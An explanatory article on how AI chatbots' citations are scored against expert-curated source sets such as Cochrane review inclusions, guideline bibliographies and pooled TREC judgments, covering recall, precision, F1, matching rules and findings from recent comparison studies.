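# Judging AI Citations Against Expert-Curated Source Sets

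## What is an expert-curated source set, and how is one made?

An expert-curated source set is a list of publications that specialists have chosen for a stated question. Review authors, guideline panels and librarians compile such lists for their own work. Researchers who study AI assistants reuse the lists by asking an assistant the same question and comparing the sources it cites with those on the list. A list used this way is called a *gold source set*. "Gold" is short for "gold standard" and means only that the list is the reference in the comparison, so it may still omit relevant publications.

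In July 2026, Liu, Jin and colleagues put twenty medical questions to three chatbots (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT running GPT-5.5) for *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026). In one prompt, a patient with high blood pressure who is considering weight-loss medicine asks whether such medicines improve the health of people with that condition. The prompt requests individual primary studies (original research, such as clinical trials) and excludes reviews and guidelines. Across all twenty questions, the chatbots named about eleven studies per answer.

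If the patient gets eleven studies back, anyone can check whether each one exists by looking it up. Most earlier research on AI citations dealt with invented references. Liu and colleagues separate these from a milder fault, a reference with a wrong year or author that still leads to one real paper. They found this kind of error in 3.0% of the 7,676 citations they had matched to a study. Another 23 citations, all from Claude, led to no real publication.

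An AI answer can cite a real study that doesn't support its claim, as when it cites a trial that measured only body weight for a claim about strokes. Checking support means comparing the source with the sentence that cites it, and developers have automated part of this. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes DeepResearch Bench, a test for deep research agents, which are AI systems that search in many steps and write a report with citations. The test uses 100 tasks designed by experts, and software verifies whether the cited sources support the claims. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) describes a similar requirement in biomedicine. The BioGen track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation of search systems, requires a system to tie each statement to specific documents and, since 2025, to find documents that contradict a claim.

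An answer can pass both checks and still mislead. Suppose there are seven sound trials of a drug, three of which favour it, and the chatbot cites only those three, describing each correctly. The answer leaves out four trials, and reading the three cited ones more closely will not reveal them. A further check is whether the answer cites the sources that someone who knows the literature would have picked. This requires a list from outside the answer.

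A search engine can list papers quickly, but its ranking can't replace the judgement of someone who has read them. PubMed, the free biomedical database of the US National Library of Medicine, sorts results by default with an algorithm called Best Match, which favours papers according to how often the search terms occur, how other papers cite them and how recent they are (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026, *BibliZap*). A careful trial from 1998 may therefore appear on the thirtieth page. If a chatbot cites that trial, the ranking shows only that the choice is unusual. To judge whether it is a worse choice than the top hit, someone has to read it and check how the investigators ran the trial, whom they enrolled and whether it addresses the patient's question. Adam (2026) makes a related point in *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search*, concluding that one can evaluate AI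 literature-search tools only in retrospect, on studies that reviewers are already known to have included.

### Four kinds of set

The most exacting lists come from systematic reviews. In a *systematic review*, researchers search for all studies that meet criteria fixed in advance, aiming to combine the results to answer one narrow question. They report both the *included studies*, which met the criteria, and the *excluded studies*, which they considered and rejected for a stated reason. Liu and colleagues took their gold source sets from twenty reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews in health care, which gave them 442 included and 932 excluded studies to compare against.

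A *guideline bibliography* is the reference list of a clinical guideline, a document in which an expert panel advises clinicians on how to diagnose or treat a condition. The panel compiles it to support its recommendations and everything else in the text.

Librarians build a more modest kind of set, consisting of a few dozen or a few hundred articles they know to be relevant, to test whether a database search works. They don't intend it to be complete.

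A source set can also consist of the papers cited in an expert survey, which is an article in which specialists review the literature of a field. Such surveys are common in computer science. *ReportBench* (2025) draws on 678 peer-reviewed surveys and uses a program to extract every reference cited in the main text. *TaxoBench* (2026) uses 72 highly cited surveys on large language models and the 3,815 papers cited in them, which its makers sorted by hand into the surveys' own categories.

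These purposes matter when an AI cites something that is not on the list. If a trial is missing from a review's included studies, either it failed a stated criterion or the search missed it. A paper may be missing from a survey only because another paper made the same point. A source's absence from a librarian's test set means almost nothing.

### How reviewers arrive at their included studies

Reviewers begin by making the question narrow enough to search for. They usually break it into participants, intervention, comparison and outcomes, and often add study design. In an example from training slides by Cochrane (2022), the participants are cyclists, the intervention is the bicycle helmet, and the design is the randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who receives the intervention. For the patient above, the participants would be adults with high blood pressure and the intervention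 a weight-loss medicine. The comparison might be a placebo, and the outcomes deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure.

Reviewers use these parts to write eligibility criteria, which they set out in a plan called a protocol before they begin the search. JBI, an organisation that publishes methods for this kind of work, has reviewers select studies by the criteria in the protocol. Setting the criteria first helps stop reviewers from adjusting them to fit the studies they favour once they have seen the results. The criteria also settle many details that the patient's question leaves open, such as whether to include twelve-week trials, people with borderline blood pressure, or trials in which everyone also followed a diet.

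Reviewers next search databases, deliberately accepting many irrelevant results so that they miss fewer relevant ones. The advice in the Cochrane slides is to express each concept in as many ways as possible, using both ordinary words from titles and abstracts and the fixed subject terms that indexers attach to articles, and then to translate the search for every database. One database is rarely enough. Sampson, Zhang and colleagues (2006), in *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard*, looked up the 2,014 trials included in 105 Cochrane reviews and found only 72% of them in MEDLINE, the main index behind PubMed. A search can also miss articles that the database holds. Bentegeac and colleagues reran the PubMed queries from 66 published reviews and retrieved, on average, 75% of the included studies that had a PubMed record. To find missing studies, reviewers search other databases,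 check the reference lists of articles they have already found, and write to experts.

The last day that the search covers is its *search date*. Whatever appeared afterwards is not in the set.

People then read the search results to decide which to keep. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on automating guidelines, reports the count at each step. It is a scoping review, which maps a field and does not pool results, but the selection works the same way. Searches of two databases and some citation searching yielded 2,577 records, or 1,679 after 898 duplicates were removed. Two reviewers separately read the titles and abstracts and discarded 1,450. They could not get the full text of 25 of the remaining 229, so they read 204 reports in full, rejected 157 and kept 47.

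Two reviewers normally assess studies at each stage. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* requires at least two people to decide on each study independently, to catch mistakes and keep one person's biases from shaping the list. In companion slides, Cochrane (2022) tells reviewers to state in the protocol how they will handle disagreements, and JBI has them discuss the case or bring in a third reviewer.

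At the full-text stage, the reviewers also record why they reject a study. Altammami and colleagues rejected 61 reports because they covered evidence synthesis in general or did not aim to automate guidelines, 41 because they concerned decision support for clinicians at the point of care, and 29 because they contained no original research. They rejected one report only because it was in Spanish.

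As that Spanish report shows, an excluded study is not necessarily irrelevant or bad. Liu and colleagues sorted the 143 excluded studies that their chatbots had cited by the reviewers' reasons for excluding them. The largest group, 37 studies, had an ineligible design, such as one without randomisation. Another 34 had the wrong intervention in some respect, such as the dose or route, and 11 had the wrong timing or length of follow-up. A patient might well want to know about some of these studies. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts were broader than the reviews' criteria, so a study could suit the question and still be ineligible for the review.

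The record of reasons is also incomplete, because it covers only the reports that reviewers read in full. Altammami and colleagues give no breakdown of reasons for the 1,450 records excluded based on title and abstract. When an AI cites a study that appears on neither of a review's lists, an outsider often cannot tell whether the reviewers excluded it at that stage or never saw it.

### How a guideline panel builds on reviews

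A guideline panel recommends what people should do, which a review alone does not. Its members are typically clinicians and methods specialists, and sometimes patients. The panel lists the decisions that clinicians face, turns each into a question in the form reviewers use, and either finds a systematic review that answers it or commissions one. Smaller bodies may search for studies themselves. *Translation and validation of PubMed and Embase search filters* describes first-aid guidelines for Flanders and for sub-Saharan Africa, whose developers ran systematic searches and wrote up the results as evidence summaries.

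Once the panel has the evidence, it rates how far to trust it. Many panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a scheme for rating the certainty of evidence and the strength of a recommendation. The panel then weighs benefits against harms, burden and cost, and agrees on wording. The traditional cycle takes 18 to 24 months, according to Altammami and colleagues.

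By then the text has collected many kinds of references. A guideline on high blood pressure, for example, might recommend a weight-loss medicine for some patients based on one or two systematic reviews and perhaps a large recent trial. But the chapter opens with the number of adults who have the condition, citing a population study. The panel also cites its previous edition and other medical societies' guidelines to explain where its advice differs. The methods section cites the GRADE papers, and a paragraph on how the drug works cites laboratory research. All of these references go into one numbered list, which usually doesn't show which ones supported the recommendation and which were background reading.

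The reference lists of systematic reviews also include papers that are not part of the evidence, so a careful evaluator does not use the whole list. For their 66 reviews, Bentegeac and colleagues had four people extract the included studies by hand and leave out references on background, general epidemiology, methods and reporting standards, which left 2,675 references. Review authors at least state which studies they included. To get only the evidence from a guideline, an evaluator has to go through it one recommendation at a time.

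A panel that relies on a systematic review may cite the review but none of the trials in it. If an AI answers the same question by citing those trials directly, its citations won't overlap with the panel's on that point, even though both rest on the same evidence.

### Known articles and relative recall

A long list of search results doesn't show whether the search missed a third of the literature or none of it, so librarians like to test a search on articles they already know it should find. *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* (Lagisz, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this collection of articles a benchmarking set and lists a dozen synonyms, including "seed studies", "validation set" and "gold standard".

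Their procedure starts before anyone has written the search. The librarian gathers candidate articles from earlier reviews, colleagues' files, recommendations and citation trails, avoiding the databases that the search will later run on. Ideally, an expert reviews the collection. She then joins the articles' identifiers with OR to see which of them a given database holds, and sets the others aside for that database. Finally, she runs the real search, combines it with the string of identifiers using AND, and counts the results. If the database holds 40 of the known articles and the search finds 30, it has found 75% of them. The ten missed articles are useful because their titles and abstracts often contain a word that nobody thought to include in the search.

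Nobody has established how many known articles a set needs. Lagisz and colleagues report that published sets for testing search filters range from 15 to 1,347 studies, and warn that a very small set gives an imprecise estimate. They also found that authors rarely report testing a search against such a set. Only one of 100 systematic reviews published in 2022 mentioned doing so, as did one of 100 Cochrane protocols from the same year.

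The 75% in the example is a *relative recall*. True recall would divide by every relevant article the database holds, and hardly anyone has that figure. Developers of search filters (ready-made search terms that pick out one type of study) used to get close to it by hand searching, which means going through journals issue by issue. Sampson and colleagues wrote the paper that turned a cheaper substitute into a general method. Others had already used it for single topics. Systematic reviewers have combed many sources and judged what they found, so one can take their included studies as the reference:

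relative recall = (included trials that the search retrieves) ÷ (included trials that MEDLINE indexes)

The 105 reviews yielded 1,456 trials indexed in MEDLINE. The broadest version of a well-known filter for randomised trials retrieved 1,422 of them (0.98), a shorter version 1,370 (0.94), and the shortest 1,322 (0.91).

Those figures may be biased, because a review entered the sample only if it had used the same filter in its own MEDLINE search, so a trial that the filter misses was less likely to be in the set. The reviewers also searched elsewhere, in a median of five databases, and 87% of the reviews drew on a large register of trials, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The first-aid project avoided the problem by building its reference sets only from searches without a filter for study design. A Swedish set of trials is partly affected. It began with 1,249 trials from 47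 government-commissioned reports, and about 80% of the final set came from reports that had used some kind of filter, according to *Combining search filters for randomized controlled trials with the Cochrane RCT Classifier*.

Sampson and colleagues acknowledge that if all the searches behind a set missed the same literature, relative recall can be high while true recall is close to zero. Their remedy is to spread this risk over many reviews. They also calculate that about 100 studies are enough to place a recall of 0.9 between roughly 0.84 and 0.96.

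Liu and colleagues made the same kind of comparison, with a chatbot in place of the database search. In the evaluation of AI citations, *recall* is the share of the gold source set that the AI cited, and it also depends on which sources the experts found.

### Pooling

People who build search engines have the same problem on a larger scale. They want to compare dozens of systems on dozens of questions but cannot commission a systematic review for each question. Instead, they use a test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a fixed list of questions called topics, and judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) traces the design to indexing experiments that Cyril Cleverdon ran at Cranfield in the 1960s. In the earliest collections, according to *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval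 Models?* (2022), a person judged every document for every topic, which is feasible only when the collection is small.

In 1975 Karen Spärck Jones and C. J. van Rijsbergen suggested a way around this, which TREC later put into practice. Many systems search the same documents, and people judge a pool of only the top results from each. Search systems are designed to rank relevant documents first, so a pool from many different systems should contain most of the relevant ones.

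TREC-COVID, a challenge held between April and July 2020, shows how an expert-curated source set is made. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (Roberts, Alam and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers gave participating teams a growing collection of coronavirus papers and, by the end, 50 topics, such as the evidence for dexamethasone as a treatment. In the first round, 56 teams took part and the collection held 51,103 articles. For each topic, the organisers pooled the top seven documents from one ranked list per team. This gave at most 392 documents per topic, and fewer in practice because the lists overlapped.

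The judges were 17 indexers from the National Library of Medicine, ten medical students, and 40 people with a medical or biomedical degree. They marked each document as relevant, partially relevant or not relevant. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) explains that TREC shows judges only the topic and the document, not which system found it, so they cannot favour one system. TREC-COVID ended with 69,318 judgments. The judges found at least partial relevance in 7.9% of the articles pooled for the topic of hand sanitiser, and in 77.3% of those pooled for the mechanism of cytokine storm, an immune overreaction.

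"Relevant" is a looser standard here than "included" in a systematic review. A document was relevant if it answered the topic's question on its own. The judges applied no protocol with criteria for study design or length of follow-up, and they accepted preprints as well as journal articles. Each document needed only one judge, whereas Cochrane would want two.

The weakness of pooling is that judges never see a document unless a contributing system ranked it near the top, and most scoring measures treat unjudged documents as not relevant. Justin Zobel showed that the quality of a pooled collection depends on how deep the pool is and how much its systems differ from one another. When the pool is deep and the systems are varied, the missing documents do little harm. They can do more harm to a later system that searches in a new way, because its best results may be documents that nobody judged.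 Roberts and colleagues suggest that researchers count the unjudged documents in their own results before trusting a score. They know of no way to find out how shallow a pool can be before the scores mislead, except to judge more documents.

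## How is an AI's list of citations scored against the set?

Scoring starts by counting how many of the AI's citations are in the gold source set. In an invented example, a systematic review of weight-loss medicines for people with high blood pressure includes 50 studies, and a chatbot answering a patient's question on the topic cites 12. Nine of the 12 are among the 50, so the chatbot has nine hits and has missed 41 studies. The other three are *out-of-set citations*, real studies that the set doesn't contain.

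These counts give the chatbot's recall:

recall = hits ÷ studies in the set = 9 ÷ 50 = 18%

*Precision* is the share of the AI's citations that are in the set:

precision = hits ÷ studies the AI cited = 9 ÷ 12 = 75%

The patient has received less than a fifth of the evidence the reviewers found, but the reviewers also chose most of what she received. An expert who later reads the three out-of-set citations may decide that some of them belong, so a precision of 75% doesn't mean that a quarter of the list is wrong.

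Researchers often combine the two figures into one, called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.18 ÷ 0.93 = 0.29

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. If the chatbot had cited one study from the set and nothing else, its precision would be 100% and its recall 2%. F1 would be about 4%, whereas the ordinary average would be 51%, far too high for an answer that omits 49 of the 50 studies.

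Very different lists can get the same combined score. A precision of 18% with a recall of 75% also gives 0.29, but it describes a long list that contains most of the evidence and many sources outside the set. A librarian might be glad to have that list, but a patient probably wouldn't. Composite scores, such as the one in the medical benchmark MedProbeBench, combine more measures and are even harder to interpret.

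Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, doesn't work here. It would give the chatbot credit for the millions of papers that both it and the reviewers left out, so a chatbot that cited nothing would score almost 100%.

### Why a short answer has low recall

A list of 12 studies can cover at most 12 of the 50, or 24%, even if every item is in the set. This is the *length ceiling*:

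length ceiling = studies the AI cited ÷ studies in the set (or 100%, if the list is longer than the set)

A list of 12 could reach a recall of at most 24% and an F1 of at most 0.39. The chatbot's recall of 18% therefore looks fairly good for a list of that length, though it would look dismal if compared with 100%. Precision is also limited when the list is longer than the set. If the review had included only ten studies, a list of 12 could not have had a precision above 83%.

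Recall depended heavily on list length when Liu and colleagues compared AI citations with Cochrane reviews. They didn't tell the models how many studies to cite, and Gemini named 3.87 per answer on average while ChatGPT named 15.80. Mean recall was 17.3% for Gemini and 63.1% for ChatGPT, although the share of cited studies that the reviews had included was slightly higher for Gemini (69.0%, against 64.6%). The reviews included 22 studies on average, and for a review of that size, recall can be at most 18% with four citations and 73% with sixteen.

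Liu and colleagues conclude that the differences in recall are largely due to how many citations each model gives. That explanation fits Gemini better than Claude. Claude's lists were 78% as long as ChatGPT's, but their recall was only 59% as high. Claude's citations were also less likely to be in the set (52.3%).

One remedy is to ask the chatbot for every eligible trial, with no limit on number. Low recall is then a fairer criticism than it is when the prompt asks a question and leaves the length open. But few patients ask for every trial, so the result describes a different use of the chatbot from theirs.

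Another option is to compare chatbots on lists of equal length, by asking each for exactly ten studies or by scoring only the first ten that each one names. Cutting lists short works well for search engines because they rank their results. A chatbot may list trials by date or in the order its text mentions them, so its first ten are not necessarily its best ten.

An evaluator can also divide recall by its ceiling. In the example, this adjusted recall is 18% ÷ 24%, or 75%, the same as the precision. The two are equal whenever the list is no longer than the set, because the set's size cancels out and leaves hits divided by list length. Adjusted recall therefore adds information only when some lists are longer than their sets. For short lists, it is simpler to report recall, precision and the number of studies cited.

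The ceiling explains why recall is low, but none of these adjustments adds the missing studies to the answer. A patient who reads four of the 22 trials still hasn't seen the other 18.

### What counts as a match

The evaluator needs rules for deciding which citations are in the set, and must first choose whether to count studies or publications. A large trial may produce a paper with the main results, another with five-year follow-up, a conference abstract and an entry in a trial registry. A systematic review treats all of these as one study. If the 50 studies in the example had produced 80 publications, the same nine hits would give a recall of 18% by study and 11% by publication.

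The AI's list also needs to be counted by study. If two of the nine matching citations were follow-up papers on trials the chatbot had already cited, the list would contain ten distinct studies, seven of them in the set. Recall would fall to 14% and precision to 70%. Liu and colleagues counted studies, following Cochrane's own practice, so citing a trial twice did not raise a chatbot's score.

The evaluator also has to decide how exact a reference must be. Liu and colleagues accepted a trial name, an author and year, a title, a registry number or the page behind a link, as long as the information led to one particular study. Software proposed the matches, and one author checked each by hand. A citation with a wrong volume number still counted as a match. If they had accepted only flawless references, Claude would have lost the largest share of its matches, since 5.9% of its matched citations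 had an error in the details, compared with 1.5% for ChatGPT and 0.2% for Gemini. Their lenient rule suits a study of which evidence chatbots find, but a stricter rule might be reasonable for a study of whether readers can trace the references.

Matching by identifier is the strictest common method. Software compares the digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that publishers give to an article, or the PubMed record number. This is fast, and anyone can repeat it. But it misses a trial that the chatbot cites through its registry entry or through a preprint, which has a separate DOI. It also misses a correct reference with a typing error in the code. Each miss lowers both recall and precision, so the scores partly reflect how the chatbot formats its references. Comparing titles, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, recovers some of the lost matches.

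Matching by topic is much looser, since a citation counts if it covers the same subject as something in the set. The three out-of-set citations in the example are probably also trials of weight-loss medicines, so precision would rise from 75% to 100% for the same list. A weak trial can count in place of a strong one on the same drug, so the score no longer measures whether the AI chose the experts' sources.

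### Averaging over questions

A study of AI citations normally covers many questions, and there are two ways to combine their scores. Suppose the chatbot also answers a second question, for which the set has ten studies. It cites ten studies, and eight of them are in the set, so its recall is 80%.

- Averaging per topic gives each question equal weight: (18% + 80%) ÷ 2 = 49%.
- Pooling adds up all the hits and divides by all the studies: (9 + 8) ÷ (50 + 10) = 28%.

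Both figures are correct. The per-topic average is the better guide to what someone with a single question can expect. The pooled figure shows how much of all the evidence the chatbot found, and the largest reviews dominate it. Very small sets can swing the per-topic average, because recall on a set of two studies can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Liu and colleagues report a mean recall of 39.2%, averaged over answers, with the same number of answers for each question. They don't give the pooled recall, but one can estimate it at roughly 30%. An answer named 10.66 studies on average, and about 61.9% of those were included in the reviews, which makes 6.6 hits against an average of 22 included studies. The estimate is crude because the share of hits may vary with the length of the list. Still, a reader who compares a per-topic figure from one study with a pooled figure from another could think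 the chatbots performed differently when only the calculation differed.

The number of questions also limits how precise an average can be. Liu and colleagues collected 720 answers but used only 20 reviews, and the 36 answers to each question have a lot in common. They therefore calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole reviews rather than single answers. The gap in recall between ChatGPT and Gemini was 45.8 percentage points, with an interval from 36.3 to 55.0.

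### Asking the same question again

A chatbot can cite different studies when someone enters the same prompt twice. Say the patient repeats her question and again gets 12 studies, nine of them in the set. Only six of those nine were also in the first answer, but recall and precision are the same as before because they don't measure overlap between answers.

Researchers measure this with *Jaccard similarity*:

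Jaccard similarity = studies in both lists ÷ studies in at least one list

Each answer has nine hits, six of which appear in both, so together the answers contain 12 different studies from the set. The similarity is 6 ÷ 12, or 0.50. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0. The scale is harsher than it looks, because two lists of equal length that score 0.50 share two thirds of their items.

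Liu and colleagues ran each prompt four times and compared every pair of answers, counting only the included studies. Mean similarity was 0.80 for ChatGPT, 0.61 for Claude and 0.56 for Gemini. Gemini's figure may be low partly because its lists were short. If two answers each contain three included studies and differ in one of them, their similarity is only 0.50. Because only included studies count, a chatbot's other citations could change completely from one run to the next without affecting its similarity score.

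A chatbot that cites the same three famous trials every time has a similarity of 1 but may have very low recall, so a stable list isn't necessarily a good one. When the list changes between runs, a single run is a poor basis for a score, and researchers should report an average over several runs.

They should not report merged runs as if they were one answer. In the example, the patient's two answers together cover 12 of the 50 studies, a recall of 24%, though neither answer reached more than 18%. Merging has a much larger effect with many runs. Across all three chatbots and all 36 answers per question, Liu and colleagues found 328 of the 442 included studies at least once, or 74.2%. They report this next to the 39.2% for a single answer, but the 74.2% is a pooled figure, so the fairer comparison is with the estimate of roughly 30%.

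### Invented references and cleaned lists

An invented reference matches nothing in the set, so it leaves recall unchanged. Its effect on precision depends on whether the evaluator counts it. Suppose nine of the chatbot's 12 references match the set and one of the other three doesn't exist. Precision is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, if the evaluator counts the invented reference, and 9 ÷ 11, or 82%, if the evaluator deletes it. If all three were invented, deleting them would raise precision to 100%. The more references a chatbot invents, the more deletion raises its precision. It is better to keep invented references in the denominator and report how many there were.

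Liu and colleagues evidently left Claude's 23 untraceable citations out of their averages for list length. The omission hardly matters in their case, because they matched 2,956 of Claude's other citations to a study.

In *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer's disease datasets*, Singhal, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots to find datasets for Alzheimer's research, such as collections of brain scans and clinical records. The chatbots' answers yielded 86 entries. The researchers checked these by hand and removed datasets on other conditions, studies still in progress, outdated versions and websites that only host other people's data. The remaining 24 datasets became the gold standard for scoring the same five chatbots.

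| Chatbot | Datasets found (of 24) | Recall | Reported precision | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 20 | 83.3% | 100% | 0.909 |
| Perplexity | 8 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.500 |
| Gemini | 5 | 20.8% | 100% | 0.345 |
| Copilot | 5 | 20.8% | 100% | 0.345 |
| ChatGPT | 2 | 8.3% | 100% | 0.154 |

Precision is 100% in every row because the researchers removed the false items before calculating it. Singhal and colleagues say this, and add that all five chatbots produced false items, ChatGPT and Gemini most often. With precision fixed at 100%, F1 depends only on recall and adds no information. Of the 86 entries, 24 (28%) passed the checks. If DeepSeek's precision had been 28%, its F1 would have been 0.42 instead of 0.909. Readers can't calculate its real F1 because the paper doesn't report the number of false items for each chatbot.

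Recall has a different flaw. The 24 datasets all came from the chatbots, so a dataset that all five missed doesn't count against any of them. Singhal and colleagues name seven such datasets, including HABS-HD, a study of ageing with large groups of Hispanic and African American participants. Adding just those seven to the list would lower DeepSeek's recall from 83% to 65%. The researchers acknowledge that a proper test needs a master list compiled without the chatbots' help.

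The recall figures also combine several prompts and rounds of searching, so they measure the results of repeated questioning rather than of a single answer. The paper also reports that all five chatbots retrieved the five most-cited datasets, which is impossible if ChatGPT found only two. The searches were run in March and April 2025 on models that their makers have since replaced. The study is now more useful as an example of how scoring can go wrong than as a ranking.

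### What researchers should report

Readers can catch such problems only if a paper explains its scoring method. For health research, the CHART Collaborative published a checklist, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025). The group first reviewed 137 studies of chatbots that summarise clinical evidence or give health advice. Fewer than 40% reported key details of how researchers questioned the chatbot, such as the date or the number of prompts. After two rounds of voting by 531 people and three panel meetings, the group settled on 12 items with 39 subitems.

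Under one subitem, authors should define the reference standard, meaning whatever they compare the chatbot's answers with. Under others, they should report their performance measures, any test of whether answers are reproducible, and the nature of each departure from the standard. The companion article, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), adds that authors should state how they defined true and false positives if they use such terms. It names evidence-based clinical guidelines as the most important source for a reference standard and also allows systematic reviews, textbooks and the investigators' own judgement.

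CHART covers only reporting, and its developers stress that it is not a tool for judging a study's quality. Singhal and colleagues defined a false positive and disclosed that they had removed such items, so they would have met that request and still reported a precision of 100%. The checklist is also written for health advice in general, and none of its subitems mentions the unit of counting, the rule for matching references or the length of the AI's list. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a recall of 18% reflects a poor choice of studies or a short answer.

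## What do comparisons with systematic reviews find?

Three leading chatbots from 2023 missed most of the studies in a set of systematic reviews and invented many of the references they gave. Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, tested the July 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, on 11 reviews about injuries and disease of the rotator cuff, part of the shoulder. They gave each model a review's inclusion criteria and asked for randomised trials that met them. GPT-4 did best, with a recall of 13.7% and a precision of 13.4%, but 28.6% of its references were invented, compared with 39.6% for GPT-3.5 and 91.4% for Bard. A reference counted as invented if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. GPT-4 named 119 references, more than the 109 in the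 reviews, so its low recall wasn't caused by short lists. Only about half of its real references were randomised trials.

Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, looked for all such research up to January 2025. They found only three studies of searching, in which AI tools missed 68% to 96% of the relevant studies. They also questioned the wider research on AI in review work, because most researchers had tested AI on a single review or whichever reviews were at hand. Many also knew the correct answers beforehand or had adjusted their prompts to get better results. Several later studies have the same weaknesses.

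### Accurate lists that stop early

By 2025, ChatGPT and Gemini each offered a deep research agent as a separate mode. *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* (Bencze, Sokolowski and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT's agent on articles about artificial intelligence in dental implant treatment. Two of the authors searched PubMed themselves on 6 May 2025 instead of using a published review. They found 124 articles and judged 23 eligible. On the same day, a colleague gave ChatGPT the same keywords, date range and criteria in a single prompt, and told it to include articles behind paywalls.

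ChatGPT reported 13 eligible articles. Eleven were among the reviewers' 23, a recall of 47.8%, and the other two did not exist. Precision was 85%, counting the invented references as errors. Bencze and colleagues also report a specificity of 98%, meaning that ChatGPT rejected 98% of the articles it should have rejected. That figure wrongly counts the two invented references among the 101 real articles that the reviewers had rejected. The paper's breakdown of the missed articles by topic also contains an error, because it adds up to 17 when ChatGPT missed 12. These results come from one prompt and one run, so another attempt might have produced a rather different recall.

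Sollini, Pini and colleagues, in *Human researchers are superior to large language models* (2025), compared six chatbots with their own review of a radioactive treatment for prostate cancer that has spread. The review included 18 studies. The researchers asked each chatbot to search PubMed, apply the review's criteria and list the eligible papers. When an answer went wrong, they repeated the criteria or asked for corrections but gave no further hints.

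In April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro with Deep Research found 13 of the 18 studies, ChatGPT found nine and Grok found eight. Claude returned a message that it had no access to PubMed instead of a list. In their discussion, Sollini and colleagues mention an invented paper alongside Gemini's 13, but their results show none for Gemini and one for Grok. The lists from Gemini and ChatGPT were incomplete but contained no errors. The team's review was already online, and in a later task Grok found it and presented its table instead of constructing one. A chatbot with web access could therefore have taken the list of studies from the review as well.

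In *Performance of large language models for ophthalmic literature retrieval*, Paris, Kleinig and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots for all publications on a topic, so a short list could not be explained by a request for only a few. The topics came from five reviews of eye conditions, which had included between 17 and 54 articles each. They ranged from a rare tumour of the eye socket to the risk of retinal breaks when the gel inside the eye comes away from the retina. The researchers put each topic to five systems: ChatGPT 5.2 in its ordinary and deep research modes, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1.

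Mean recall ranged from 0.16 for Gemini to 0.41 for ChatGPT's deep research mode. Mean precision was much higher, from 0.78 for Claude and Gemini to 1.00 for both modes of ChatGPT. The systems invented almost nothing, and their errors were mostly what Paris and colleagues call "scope drift". For example, an answer about linear scleroderma around the eye cited an article on eye complications of systemic sclerosis, a related disease. The 25 answers cited 20 irrelevant or incorrect articles, 10 of them in a single answer by Claude.

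The lists were short despite the request, with fewer than ten articles in 16 of the 25 answers. Paris and colleagues suspect that the length of the output was limited, because recall was lowest on the broader topics. A limit could explain why ChatGPT's deep research mode found only 13 of the 54 articles in the largest review, but not why it listed only three articles on retinal breaks, all of them correct. The retinal breaks review had 19 articles, as did the one on scleroderma, for which the same mode found 11. It had room to list more than three, since it had listed at least 13 for the largest review, so it must have stopped for some other reason.

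Paris and colleagues used only five topics, so they could not establish which system was better. Recall differed among the five as a group, but no difference between any two remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

### Longer lists miss studies too

*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) provides a test of whether AI systems miss experts' sources only because their lists are too short. The gold source set was the 19 articles behind one table in a 2006 review of how calcium binds to troponin C, a protein in heart muscle. The review was not systematic. Its measurements were collected for a mathematical model of the heart's contraction, so the set reflects the reviewers' judgement more than fixed criteria. Romanov and colleagues ran seven deep research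 agents five times each, asking for up to 20 articles published before 2005, so each list could be as long as the experts' list.

Claude Opus 4.8 named an average of 20.6 articles per run, enough to cover the whole 19-article set. Its mean recall was 53.7%, or about ten articles, so roughly half of its list was outside the set. GPT-5.5 had the next-highest mean recall, at 38.9%. Opus's recall ranged from 37% to 74% across runs of the same prompt, so a single run could have given a misleading estimate of its average.

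Elicit, a commercial research assistant, shows more of how it selects papers than a chatbot does. It retrieves the 500 papers it ranks as most relevant from Semantic Scholar, a free index of research, and screens them against criteria that the user can edit. In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) compared Elicit's selection with four published syntheses, which covered the harms of vaping, the cost-effectiveness of promoting physical activity, drugs in fertility treatment, and breast reconstruction. They rewrote each review's question for Elicit and adjusted the screening criteria to match the review's.

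Elicit's mean recall was 39.5%, ranging from 25.5% for physical activity to 69.2% for fertility treatment. Its mean precision was 41.8%. The recall figures include 11 eligible studies that Elicit found and the original reviewers had missed. Mean recall would have been about 36% against the original lists alone.

Lau and Golder could inspect all 500 papers that Elicit retrieved for each question, so they could see at which step it lost a study. Of the 125 included studies missing from its final selections, 91 were never among the 500. Elicit retrieved the other 34 and then rejected them. It rejected one study of breast reconstruction that met every criterion, because the study scored exactly 4.8 and the cut-off required more than 4.8. Semantic Scholar held 76 of the 91 studies that Elicit failed to retrieve, so most of the losses came from the ranking and few from gaps in the index.

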